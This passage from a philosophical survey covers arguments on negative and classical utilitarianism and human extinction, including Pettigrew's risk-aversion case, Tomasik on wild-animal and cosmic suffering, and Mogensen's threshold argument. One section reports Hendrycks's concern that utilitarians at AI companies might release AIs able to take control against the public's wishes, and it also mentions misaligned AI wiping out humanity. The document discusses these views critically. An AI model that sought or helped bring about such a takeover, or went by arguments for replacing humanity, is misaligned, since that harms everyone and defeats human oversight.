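Knutsson's argument is a comparison, so it works only against critics whose own theory has the same problem. These include classical utilitarians and, he expects, prioritarians. They may even include some people who aren't pure consequentialists. He imagines a theory in which beauty and wellbeing both have value and people should be courageous. If a courageous person could replace this world with a happier and more beautiful one, that theory would seem to imply that they should.

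Someone who believes in a side constraint against killing can accept everything Knutsson says and conclude that both theories are wrong. They have as much reason as before to accept Smart's premise that the ruler's act is wicked, and they can take the replacement argument to show that the classical theory is mistaken in the same way as the negative one. Knutsson concludes only that elimination cases are no reason to prefer the classical theory to the negative one.

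Some consequentialists could also avoid the replacement argument by holding that we should make existing people happy rather than create new happy people. On this view, the happiness of beings who don't yet exist can't justify killing those who do. This deals with both of the Suboptimal cases, and with the pinprick paradise, because the happiness of the people already living there still counts. But if these consequentialists also accept the Asymmetry, and count future people's misery but not their happiness, a long future with some miserable lives in each generation could look worse than no future, which would lead back to Smart's conclusion.

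### Gustafsson's search for a case without a counterpart

Johan Gustafsson largely accepts Knutsson's point. Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, grants that many objections to the negative theory have classical counterparts and therefore have little force when we compare the two. So he looks for one that has no counterpart. Magnus Vinding sets out his main example, Bliss versus Torture, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. The same people live for the same length of time in both of its outcomes:

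- In A, everyone has a century of pure bliss and then feels a pinprick.
- In B, one person endures a century of torture, and everyone else has a century with no pleasure and no pain.

If the torture is as bad as a billion pinpricks, a negative utilitarian has to choose B whenever the population is larger than a billion. Yet A seems better for everyone, is more equal, and contains no torture.

Vinding replies that many negative utilitarians would choose A, because they think torture is worse than any number of pinpricks. He also suggests removing the bliss, so that the people in A have a neutral century followed by a pinprick. A classical utilitarian then chooses the torture too. He thinks we are repelled by adding up trivial pains until they outweigh an agony, and both theories do that in their standard forms.

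He then offers a classical counterpart, Torture for Micro Pleasures. In one outcome, everyone has a neutral century followed by one tiny pain. In the other, one person endures a century of torture, while everyone else has fifty years of tiny pains, fifty years of tiny pleasures that cancel them out, and then two more tiny pleasures. By the classical count, each of the others is three units better off in the second outcome, because they gain two pleasures and avoid one pain. If the torture is again as bad as a billion tiny pains, a classical utilitarian has to choose the second outcome for any population above about 333 million.

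Gustafsson anticipated an example like this, and says that anyone who finds the second outcome unattractive is probably imagining the pleasures as too weak. If the pleasures match the pains in intensity, he argues, most people would be better off with them. Vinding answers that the two sides disagree about whether a pleasure can make up for a pain in the first place, and that Gustafsson has said nothing about the person in agony for a century. Vinding also gives a harsher version, in which everyone else has fifty years of torture and fifty years of equally intense pleasure, followed by one tiny pleasure. With enough people, a classical utilitarian prefers this to a century in which nobody feels anything good or bad. Vinding doubts that many people would want such a life. In an informal survey of 99 people, about 45 per cent said they would not accept one minute of intense suffering for any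 number of extra happy years.

The examples have the same structure. By each theory's own accounting, everybody except the torture victim is better off in the outcome the theory recommends. But nearly everyone would take Gustafsson's century of bliss and a pinprick over a century of nothing, whereas Vinding's cases require us to imagine pleasures and pains of equal intensity, and people disagree about what that means. Vinding points out that Epicureans and many Buddhists would prefer the century of nothing, and that the size of a majority is a strange test of a moral theory. A majority is a poor test of truth, but counterexamples persuade people through shared reactions, and far more people will share the one Gustafsson relies on.

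Gustafsson also argues against the view that severe pain is worse than any amount of milder pain. He compares two outcomes. In one, everyone has a century of bliss, and then one person briefly feels the mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone has a century of pain just below that level. On this view, the second outcome is better. Vinding replies much as he did to Ord's continuity argument. But if the line falls between mild discomfort and genuine pain, as he suggests it might, preventing one person's moment of genuine pain justifies a century of discomfort for everyone, which is not much easier to accept.

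None of Gustafsson's cases involves killing. Like Ord's worse-for-everyone argument, they are objections to the negative theory of value, and Knutsson's comparison doesn't answer them.

### Risk aversion and extinction

Richard Pettigrew's argument in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022) makes the classical theory's position worse, because it needs neither successors nor a future that is bad on average. It combines the classical ranking of outcomes with the dislike of risk that most people have. His target is longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities concern the long-term future, including preventing human extinction. Longtermists usually choose by expected utility, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Pettigrew thinks choosing this way is a mistake. Utilitarianism ranks the outcomes, but it leaves open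 how to choose when we don't know which outcome an action will bring about.

He gives the example of a birdwatcher called Sheila, who enjoys each new species as much as the last. She is certain to see 49 new species at one nature reserve. At another, she has a 50 per cent chance of seeing 100 and a 50 per cent chance of seeing none. The second has the higher expected value, at 50 species, but it seems rational for Sheila to choose the first.

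Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows for this. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best. The weight of each outcome is

R(chance of doing at least that well) − R(chance of doing better),

where R is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. If R(x) = x, the weights are ordinary probabilities. If R(x) = x^1.5, bad outcomes get more weight and good ones less. Someone with that attitude would be about equally happy with 35 certain species and an even chance of 100.

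Pettigrew then imagines a donor who can do nothing or give to one of two charities: the Happy Future Fund, which tries to give humanity a long and happy future, or the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity. The unit of value is one year of extremely happy human life. The table's last two columns show how each donation changes the probabilities, in units of 1 in 10 billion. Pettigrew admits that the figures are speculative.

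| Future | Value | Probability now | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in a million | +3 | −2 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | Almost 1 | +2 | −2 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | 1 in 1,000 | −6 | +6 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in a billion | +1 | −2 |

The Happy Future Fund has by far the highest expected utility. It makes a miserable future slightly more likely, because an effort to secure a long and happy future may produce a long and miserable one, but it adds three times as much to the chance of a happy one. With R(x) = x^1.5, the extra chance of misery gets a weight of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and that of happiness only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³. The possible harm then counts more than 300 times as much as the possible benefit, so the Quiet End Foundation ranks best and the Happy Future Fund worst.

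Pettigrew goes further and argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose this way. Suppose the leader of eight roped climbers has to decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch and can't consult the others. Three would rather turn back and five would rather go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because when a choice could seriously harm other people, the views of the cautious ones should count for more. Most people are cautious, and a decision about extinction affects everyone.

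In the published version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), Pettigrew expects many readers to treat this as a reductio of the longtermists' theory of value or of their consequentialism, but he stays agnostic. Handfield reaches a related conclusion in *A good exit* without relying on Pettigrew's model. He argues that impartial reasons will probably come to favour hastening the end of our species, and that the main reasons to prolong its existence will be the attachments and projects of the last few generations.

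In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) reply to each part of Pettigrew's argument. They think the climbing case has a simpler explanation, which is that we shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient is.

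They also argue that nobody can consistently follow the risk attitudes of future people, because our choices affect who those people will be. In their example, someone can have a child now or a different child later. The first child might be very happy or very unhappy, and will grow up to be cautious. The second will certainly have a merely satisfactory life, and will grow up to love risk. The cautious child's attitude favours waiting for the safe life and the risk-loving child's favours taking the gamble, so whichever child the parent has, the choice is wrong by that child's attitude.

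Their third reply is that hastening extinction is a bad way to prevent a miserable future. It would be better to work directly against dangers such as permanent totalitarianism, which would make good futures more likely rather than extinction. Humanity would also be very unlikely to choose extinction, and a violent attempt to cause it could leave the survivors with the kind of future it was meant to prevent.

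This third reply is convincing as practical advice, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh admit in a note that it leaves open whether earlier extinction might be better than later extinction if those were the only options. They argue that those are not our only options. A negative utilitarian can likewise reply that our options differ from those of Smart's ruler, who can only use the weapon or leave it alone. A classical utilitarian who finds the reply good enough against Pettigrew has no obvious reason to reject it when a negative utilitarian uses it.

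Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also show that avoiding risk is not the same as avoiding suffering. Suppose that our planet and another share the same fate, with a 30 per cent chance of both becoming dystopias and a 70 per cent chance of both becoming utopias. We could go extinct now, or wait and see whether we develop a way to end civilisation on the other planet too. If a utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and extinction 0, then under R(x) = x² extinction now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, so risk aversion favours extinction now. Someone who wants to prevent great suffering has a reason to wait, because waiting might spare the other planet a dystopia. Pettigrew's argument therefore differs from negative utilitarianism, since it ranks outcomes exactly as classical utilitarianism does and still favours extinction.

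### The charge against utilitarians at AI companies

In Suboptimal Earth, the replacements could be sentient machines. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that people at AI companies might bring something like this about. If AIs can feel pleasure, they may be able to feel far more of it than we can, using fewer resources and in far greater numbers. They would then be real versions of the "utility monster", a creature imagined in an old objection to utilitarianism, which gets so much pleasure from whatever it receives that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have suggested a compromise in which such AIs receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans keep the rest. Hendrycks thinks that if utilitarians had to choose between humans and these AIs, they would almost certainly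 choose the AIs.

He allows that perhaps none of the people he has in mind would endorse human extinction, but he fears that they would accept a risk of it. Suppose the public voted to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians who thought this would deprive the universe of an enormous amount of happiness might release AIs that could take control, even if extinction might follow. He calls their influence an "insider threat" and wants the US government to block it once AI development depends less on individual researchers.

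Jamieson and Knutsson use the replacement argument to ask what follows from a theory, whereas Hendrycks uses it as a charge against real people, asking what the theory's followers might do. His charge holds only if these people put total wellbeing above everything else, believe that AIs would have more of it, and are willing to act on that belief against everyone's wishes. His evidence for this is thin. He cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally superior to us. But this is only one person's estimate, and someone can think AIs would be morally better without being a utilitarian. Hendrycks also points to personal connections with effective altruism, including marriages and a shared house, which show very little about what anyone would do. His better evidence is an explicit argument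 by Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher, for handing control to philosophically reflective AIs.

The person who shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, didn't accept its conclusions but thought it described the movement better than most critics do, and that members needed a good answer. One commenter replied that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about human extinction, and that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs might have no wellbeing, or mostly suffer, or fail to create a good future. Another argued that even someone who wanted to fill the universe with happy AIs would first have to solve alignment, because a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals instead of anyone's happiness. A third doubted this, since a misaligned AI might still be very good at making itself happy.

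These replies give utilitarians good reasons not to replace humanity in anything like present circumstances. Utilitarians who give them can still accept that replacement would be right if the AIs were happier and nothing went wrong. Negative utilitarians answer Smart in much the same way when they argue that destroying the world wouldn't reduce suffering in practice. Anyone who accepts this kind of answer from one group should be willing to consider it from the other.

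One of the commenters also complained that Hendrycks treats impartial concern for everyone as false because he dislikes its conclusions. Impartiality would have required slave owners to free their slaves, and they would have disliked that conclusion too. This is a fair objection to his method, but it applies equally to Smart, who assumed that the ruler's act was wicked. A classical utilitarian who dismisses horror at replacement as a prejudice can't then use horror at world destruction to refute negative utilitarianism.

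Hendrycks proposes his own theory, Eigenism, as an alternative. It weights our concern for others by how closely connected they are to us, so it doesn't require humans to be replaced by happier strangers. But it also reduces concern for a person as the number of copies of that person grows. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a critique that predates the September essay, points out that under Eigenism, if an exact copy of Earth existed elsewhere, it wouldn't be bad for everyone here to die. Copies of Earth are much less likely than happy machines, but in this case whoever killed us wouldn't even have to replace us.

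## The reply that reducing suffering would not in practice mean ending life

Several defenders of negative utilitarianism accept R. N. Smart's reasoning about his ruler but deny that anyone will ever be in the ruler's position. David Pearce, for example, argues that nobody could plan the end of all life without causing distress. In the BLTC Research essay on pinpricks, he adds that most people will never agree to end life and that the familiar kinds of catastrophe wouldn't kill everyone. He thinks any plan to end life would fail and only add to suffering, so a negative utilitarian has a duty to oppose it.

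Pearce also thinks there is a better way to end suffering. He expects drugs and gene therapy to raise people's moods safely and permanently, parents to choose genes that make their children happier, and cultured meat to replace farming. Eventually people could redesign ecosystems so that wild animals no longer suffer. He admits that this is speculative, but most of it wouldn't require anyone to believe in negative utilitarianism, since parents already want happy children.

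If humans were the only beings who suffered, a strict negative utilitarian would still prefer Smart's weapon to Pearce's programme, because abolishing suffering over several centuries would allow more of it than a painless end tomorrow. The programme could be preferable only if humans would prevent suffering that would continue without them.

### Wild animals and the return of life

If humanity alone disappeared, most other animals would remain. Brian Tomasik, whose essays have shaped much of this debate, believes that hunger, disease and predation in the wild cause most animal suffering. He also thinks that people reduce this suffering, mainly by accident, when they take over land where animals would have lived. In Reducing Suffering's *Strategic Considerations for Moral Antinatalists*, he estimates that humans have cut wild-animal populations by perhaps 10 per cent or more.

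His figure for a single person is startling. He estimates that a typical human prevents about 14 million insect-years of suffering each year, and that each insect-year includes about ten painful deaths. An American lives for about 79 years, so one birth in the United States prevents at least

1.4 × 10⁷ × 10 × 79 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁰

insect lives, or 11 billion. Tomasik concludes that people who persuade others not to have children may be increasing suffering, and that voluntary human extinction would probably leave wild animals with more violence and starvation than before.

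He acknowledges enormous uncertainty. The figure matters only if insects can suffer and their lives are bad for them, and both assumptions are controversial. But the number is so large that even if an insect counted for a thousandth as much as a person, one birth would still prevent the equivalent of 11 million short and painful lives.

In *Antinatalism and reducing suffering*, Magnus Vinding uses the same point against the philosopher David Benatar, who opposes having children. Vinding complains that Benatar considers the harm people do to animals but not the animal births people prevent. Vinding adds that habitat loss is also only part of a complete analysis.

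A weapon that killed all sentient life would also end the suffering of wild animals, but sentient life could evolve again. Knutsson finds this point in Acton and Watkins's reply to R. N. Smart and in a later article by J. J. C. Smart. Tomasik thinks Earth could support complex life for about 800 million more years, which leaves plenty of time for animals to evolve again. Knutsson is less sure that a new technological civilisation would have time to develop before the planet became uninhabitable.

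### Suffering beyond Earth

The considerations so far mostly favour keeping humanity around, but Tomasik thinks they reverse if our descendants settle other planets. People on Earth displace other animals, whereas settlers would add life to places where it is rare or absent. Wild animals may suffer on Earth for another 800 million years, but settlers could spread suffering to billions of planets for trillions of years.

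Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, puts the chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 per cent. This estimate excludes happiness. Settlers might seed planets with wildlife, or simulate evolution or warfare in such detail that the simulated creatures felt pain. Their computers might rely on "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program that resemble the pain processes in our brains closely enough to suffer. Tomasik also allows for sources of suffering that nobody has imagined yet.

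Pearce hopes instead for "cosmic rescue missions" to relieve the suffering of animals on other planets. Tomasik replies that nobody has found any such animals, that most alien life may be too simple to suffer, and that environmentalists might want to leave it alone. He also argues that life on a planet's surface uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured more of it could run vastly more minds than rescuers would find on planets. Total suffering would then probably rise unless hardly any of those minds suffered, even if the galaxy were full of miserable animals and our descendants meant to save them all.

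If humanity does not colonise space, however, aliens might. Suppose that colonisation guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering, while colonisation by aliens would cause 1 unit. If humanity stays at home and aliens arrive with probability P, the expected suffering is P units. Human colonisation would therefore cause less expected suffering if P is above 50 per cent.

Tomasik thinks this calculation is too generous to us, because human values might not stay in control. Competition could wear them away, or a rogue AI could replace us. If there is an even chance of this, and the result would be as bad as alien colonisation, the expected suffering from an Earth-based civilisation rises to

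0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

P now has to exceed 75 per cent, and Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that aliens would come. He is also unsure that humans would do less harm. We may be more compassionate than the average alien civilisation, but our simulations would probably contain minds more like our own, and he is more confident that such minds can suffer.

### Failed attempts

Comparing a world with people to a world without them leaves out how someone would get from one to the other. Smart's ruler has a weapon that always works, but a real attempt to cause human extinction would almost certainly fail, and the survivors would have to live with the damage.

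Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, point out that most events that could end humanity are far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people and leave civilisation in ruins than to cause extinction. They fear that the survivors would develop powerful technologies in an arms race and lose much of the concern for others that societies have slowly developed. They roughly estimate that preventing such catastrophes is worth about half as much in the long run as preventing extinction.

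Misaligned AI is an exception, because it could wipe out humanity. But Knutsson notes that an AI capable of that would probably expand into space to pursue its goals, and would create vast numbers of sentient beings. Tomasik imagines an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would need scientists, engineers and robots, many of them possibly sentient, and it might experiment on other minds. A negative utilitarian who welcomed human extinction by AI could therefore see far more suffering than before.

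### The sum in invented numbers

Suppose that if people survive, they will suffer 20 units, and wild animals will suffer 40 units after people have helped them. If people vanish, wild animals will suffer 80 units. Survival is then better, with a total of 60 units of suffering rather than 80. The table adds two more possibilities one at a time.

| Assumptions | Suffering if people survive | Suffering if people vanish |
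|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 20 + 40 = 60 | 80 |
| Add a 10% chance that survivors spread 500 more units through space | 60 + 50 = 110 | 80 |
| Also add a 10% chance that another civilisation spreads 500 units if people vanish | 110 | 80 + 50 = 130 |

The answer changes with each new row. In the second row, survival is the worse option if the chance of spreading suffering is above 4 per cent. In the third, survival is better again if the chance that another civilisation spreads suffering is above 6 per cent.

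In the second row, a negative utilitarian would prefer people to vanish, because total suffering would fall from 110 units to 80. If a failed attempt to bring this about would raise the total by 30 units, to 140, then an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success would lead to an expected 139.4 units of suffering (0.01 × 80 + 0.99 × 140). Trying would reduce expected suffering only if the chance of success were above 50 per cent. So a negative utilitarian can consistently believe that an empty world would be better and that trying to bring it about would be a terrible mistake.

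Critics have two objections to this kind of reply. The first is that it depends on facts nobody knows. Raising the chance that survivors spread suffering in the second row from 3 per cent to 5 per cent reverses the theory's conclusion about whether humanity should exist, and nobody can estimate such a chance anywhere near that precisely.

The other complaint is that the reply condemns killing for the wrong reason. In the first row, killing everyone is wrong because it would leave 80 units of suffering instead of 60. The theory counts only the 20 units that people suffer and the 40 they spare wild animals. If people didn't spare animals that suffering, the theory would give no reason to keep them alive. Ord observes that most of us want humanity to continue because we see something positive in it, which is a reason a strict negative utilitarian can't give. Others would add that killing people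 wrongs them, whatever it does to the total.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering reply to Ord, Vinding cites Teo Ajantaival's distinction between a theory's purely theoretical implications and its practical ones. Anyone worried about what negative utilitarians might do should care mostly about the practical implications, and the practical reply gives negative utilitarians strong reasons not to attempt violence. But Smart was testing the theory itself, and he stipulated that the weapon works. The facts about wild animals and aliens can't rebut his objection, because he could change his example until they no longer mattered.

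Vinding's *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* suggests relying on virtues when long-term effects are hard to foresee. A person can try to be compassionate and effective at relieving suffering, and may find it more ethical to have basic virtues than to lack them. This is a more reliable reason not to kill than a guess about aliens, but it goes beyond minimising suffering because it treats good character as morally important in its own right.

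### The dispute over preventing extinction

The same uncertainties affect the more ordinary decision of whether people who prioritise suffering should support work to prevent human extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the case for such work is very strong on many moral views. They concede that it is weaker for people who care mainly about preventing suffering, because space colonisation could look bad to them even if the future were much happier than the present. Anthony DiGiovanni, writing from a suffering-focused view, thinks they are still too optimistic.

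Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue first that pessimists should fear other civilisations more than our own. They imagine Ana, who expects human colonisation of space to do more harm than good. Her values probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain, so her descendants are more likely than aliens to share them. She should therefore expect alien colonisation to be even worse, which should make her less opposed to human survival.

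DiGiovanni calculates that human survival is the lesser evil only if space colonisation by nonhumans would be more than 1/p times as bad as ours, where p is the chance that nonhumans colonise space if humans die out. If that chance is 50 per cent, their colonisation would have to be more than twice as bad, as in Tomasik's first calculation. DiGiovanni sees no good evidence that it would be. We have only one species to judge from, and its record includes a widening concern for strangers as well as genocide and factory farming. Later colonisers would also reach less of the universe, and so could do less harm.

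Brauner and Grosse-Holz also suggest that the universe may already contain suffering that our descendants could relieve. In their rough estimate, future people spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on directly opposed ones. DiGiovanni puts the ratio at 10 at most, because many well-meaning people will want to spread life, which would spread suffering too. With the rest of the estimate unchanged, this lower ratio makes the expected harm larger than the expected relief. Neither ratio rests on data, so the exercise mainly shows how much the result depends on a guess about human nature.

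DiGiovanni regards wild animals on Earth as one of the best reasons for a suffering-focused person to want humanity to survive, but doubts that people will help these animals by default, since conservationists and many vegans would resist. Even a tiny chance of spreading wildlife could also cancel the benefit. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that our descendants will fill a million Earth-sized planets with wild animals, or simulations of them, the expected extra suffering is one Earth's worth, as much as they could prevent by ending all wild-animal suffering here.

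Another argument is that humanity could wait, learn more and then decide whether to colonise space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves give this argument little weight, because people wise enough to hold back would probably have colonised space fairly humanely anyway, while the indifferent or malicious agents who would do the most harm wouldn't wait. When they modelled a future whose value probably lay between −0.9 and 0.9, the option to wait added only 0.07.

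Their best argument is that efforts to prevent extinction also tend to prevent lesser catastrophes and to promote peace and international coordination, which would make the development of AI safer. DiGiovanni largely agrees that these things are good, but thinks that someone who wants them should work on them directly. The two positions are compatible, since work can do some good without being the best use of a person's time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, similarly argues that preventing extinction makes a future more likely but often does little to make that future better.

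At the end of their article, Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine the person who should be most sceptical of their conclusion, someone who focuses strongly on suffering, has unusual values and doesn't expect to change their mind. They think that even for this person, targeted work against extinction is "somewhat unexciting or neutral", and work against misaligned AI is probably good because such an AI would colonise space too. DiGiovanni disagrees most clearly about AI, and very tentatively finds it plausible that a misaligned AI would spread slightly less suffering than humans would.

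*Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, a later reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, came out of an exercise in which participants agreed in advance to criticise a popular view. It adds that the effect of human extinction depends on whether other animals die too. The contributor who made this case still favoured efforts to prevent extinction in the end, because an AI that deliberately creates good things seems much more likely than an AI that deliberately creates bad things, which is a good reason for a classical utilitarian but not for a strict negative utilitarian.

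Nobody in this exchange recommends trying to make extinction more likely. DiGiovanni argues against it because an attempt could cause a lesser catastrophe, discredit the cause of reducing suffering and betray people with other values, and because the moral views behind it might be mistaken. The practical question is how much money and effort to spend on keeping humanity alive, and how much on making the future less cruel if humanity does survive.

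### Compromise and reputation

Tomasik expects space colonisation to increase suffering, but he doesn't want people who share his values to fight it. He thinks they would lose, because others will keep developing the technology and will end up with most of the power and a strong wish to expand. In his view, a bargain is much more likely to get them part of what they want than fighting is to bring complete success, which he considers very unlikely. He would accept other people's ambitions in space in return for stronger safeguards against suffering there.

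Tomasik (2013) illustrates in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* why both sides can gain from compromising. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means losing most habitats. In his example, if they fight, each side has a 50 per cent chance of controlling the first AI with human-like general abilities and getting everything it wants. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so the expected value of fighting is 50 for both.

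But the ecologists care more about large animals and the diversity of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could therefore remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, choosing the ones the ecologists would miss least. If the ecologists consider the result 60 per cent as good as total victory, both sides are guaranteed 60 per cent of the value of total victory.

The bargain works because each side can satisfy its most important wishes first. It fails for someone who values each additional unit of resources more than the last. Tomasik imagines an agent who thinks a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size. This agent would prefer an even chance of using all the matter in reach, M, which is worth ½M², to a guaranteed half, which is worth only ¼M². Tomasik expects such agents to be rare. He also warns that a compromise reflects each side's power rather than the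 merit of its values, so a small group should expect a small share.

A group that breaks its agreements may not get even that. Tomasik's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) describes two rival groups at a fair. Each can help organise the fair or work only on its own stall. Each group values its own new supporters at 1 and its rival's at −½. The first number in each cell below is the first group's result.

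| | Second group helps with the fair | Second group works on its stall |
|---|---|---|
| First group helps with the fair | 10, 10 | −2.5, 20 |
| First group works on its stall | 20, −2.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Whatever the rival does, a group gains 10 by neglecting the fair. But if both do so, each gets 7.5 instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Selfishness might be rational if the groups never met again, but the fair may return next year. Tomasik cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which the most successful strategies never betrayed the other player first but did respond to betrayal. Tomasik likewise recommends helping people with other values when it requires little sacrifice, and withdrawing that help if they don't reciprocate.

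Reputation makes the case stronger. Tomasik says a few violent activists can tarnish the whole animal movement, and he wants to prevent "suffering reducers" from becoming a term of hatred in the same way. Most people already want to prevent suffering, so a movement devoted to preventing it has much goodwill to lose. He also advises against secretly betraying other people's values, because one slip could ruin a reputation and dishonesty may show in ways a person doesn't notice. He thinks it is best to really want to help people with other values.

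Pearce's tactical advice fits poorly with this. He suggests that negative utilitarians drop the label and openly give weight to the positive goals that other people value, because this is the most effective way to reduce suffering. Tomasik also recommends supporting other people's goals. But a colleague who learned that someone's stated concern for happiness was only a tactic would have good reason to wonder what else they had said as a tactic.

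For a small movement in the real world, the argument from cooperation is more dependable than the calculations about space. It holds whether or not colonisation would increase suffering, and it requires a reliable estimate only of how other people respond to betrayal. But it gives Smart's ruler no reason to hold back, because the ruler has all the power and nobody would be left alive to retaliate or remember.

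### Similar agents elsewhere

Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote a section of the essay on being nice, offers an argument that could apply even to the ruler. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma between two people who make decisions the same way. If one of them cooperates, the other probably will too, so each has a reason to cooperate even if they will never meet again. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this idea superrationality.

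Oesterheld doubts that it applies to most dealings between humans, because we don't reason alike closely enough. But if the universe is vast or infinite, or one of many, there are probably agents elsewhere who think about decisions exactly as we do but have different values. Some of them may care about what happens here, as we may care about what happens where they are. If we respect their values, that is evidence that they respect ours, although neither group can affect the other.

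Knutsson applies this to killing everyone. Someone who chooses to kill for the sake of their own values should think it slightly more likely that similar agents elsewhere will do things that are bad by those values. The change is small because one decision is only one piece of evidence. But if enough such agents face decisions with high enough stakes, even a small change could outweigh whatever the killing would achieve locally. Knutsson thinks the argument applies equally to classical utilitarians who might otherwise replace us.

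The argument depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, in which an act can be worth doing because of what it indicates as well as what it causes. It also requires that enough similar agents exist who care about what happens on Earth. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a later discussion of the idea, is openly speculative, and suggests that future decision-makers will be better able to act on it because they will know more about which other values exist. Smart's original calculation would still apply for a ruler who rejected the theory of choice or believed the universe was small.

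## Views that call an empty world better but forbid killing

Some thinkers who give priority to suffering answer R. N. Smart by accepting that an empty world would be better than ours but denying that anyone may kill to bring it about. This answer doesn't depend on forecasts about wild animals or aliens.

Smart's argument combines the claim that a world with nobody in it is better than a world with suffering with the claim that someone who can bring about the better world may do so. Anyone who denies that we must always bring about the best outcome can accept the first claim and still call the ruler a murderer.

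Three cases show how such views differ. Someone might kill everyone violently. Someone might press a button that ends every life instantly, painlessly and without warning. Or everyone might freely decide not to have children, so that humanity dies out over a century or so.

### The case for the ranking

The simplest way to conclude that an empty world is better is to deny that anything has positive value. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024), a collection of essays by Teo Ajantaival, describes a family of such views, on which creating something good cannot by itself counterbalance suffering elsewhere.

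Knutsson (2023), in *My moral view*, holds that an empty world is the best possible world, and that adding happy people to a barren planet would not improve it. He also denies that any experience is positive. He thinks the best anyone can feel is undisturbed, and that people who feel better are just less bored, lonely, uncomfortable or otherwise troubled. In his view, disturbances can explain every difference in how good people feel, and it is simpler to believe in disturbance and its absence than in positive, negative and neutral experiences.

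A contented person who unexpectedly hears a favourite song seems to feel better without having been troubled beforehand. Knutsson has to say that some unnoticed dissatisfaction has gone, which seems hard to check. He grants that he may not know what other people's best experiences are like, though he has been in the situations people tend to call the best moments of their lives. He also admits that the direct case for any moral view, including his own, soon rests on what a person finds reasonable.

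Someone who believes that pleasure is good can also call an empty world better, if they think that some suffering is too bad for any amount of happiness to make up for it. Vinding's *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering* gives the example of two children who must either both ride a roller coaster or both stay off. One would love the ride, the other would find it very unpleasant, and both will be perfectly fine if they stay off. The common-sense choice is to keep both children off, but we may favour it because nobody should force a frightened child onto a ride, which is a judgement about how to treat people and not about which outcome is better.

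Knutsson adds that some people who have suffered terribly say nothing could make up for it, and he thinks we should respect their judgement. But other survivors are glad to have lived, and by the same reasoning we should respect their judgement too.

### Mogensen's argument from plausible premises

In *The weight of suffering*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) derives a lexical threshold from assumptions that many people already accept. On this view, some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes the world worse, however many wonderful lives come with it. Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion.

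A lousy life here means one that is only just not worth living. Mogensen assumes that some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives. He also assumes that however many wonderful lives we add to the world, the addition makes things worse if enough lousy lives come with them. His other three assumptions are structural. We can compare any two populations (completeness). If one population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third (transitivity). People whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better (separability).

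The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than some number of lousy lives, say a million.
2. Then two tortured lives would be no worse than two million lousy lives, and ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than 10¹⁶ lousy lives.
3. But ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of lousy lives. So even one tortured life must be worse than any number of lousy lives.
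4. Now add any number of wonderful lives to the world, along with enough lousy lives to make the whole addition bad.
5. Replace those lousy lives with one tortured life. This makes the addition worse still.
6. So no number of wonderful lives can make up for one tortured life.

In his continuity argument, Ord reasons in the opposite direction, from the lack of any sharp break between pains to the lack of a threshold. If Mogensen's conclusion is true and the future will contain even one life below the threshold, it would be better if nobody else ever came into existence. Mogensen considers this the greatest drawback of accepting the conclusion.

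Rejecting the premises has drawbacks too. Mogensen can't take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. Without separability, the value of having children could depend on how well people lived in the distant past, but Derek Parfit remarked that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children. Completeness is easier to give up, because some populations may be neither better nor worse than others, nor equally good. But the other premises still imply that no number of wonderful lives can make up for ten billion tortured ones. Mogensen cites an estimate that we should expect 10²⁸ future people. If each had even a one in 10¹⁸ chance of being tortured, we should expect ten billion tortured lives.

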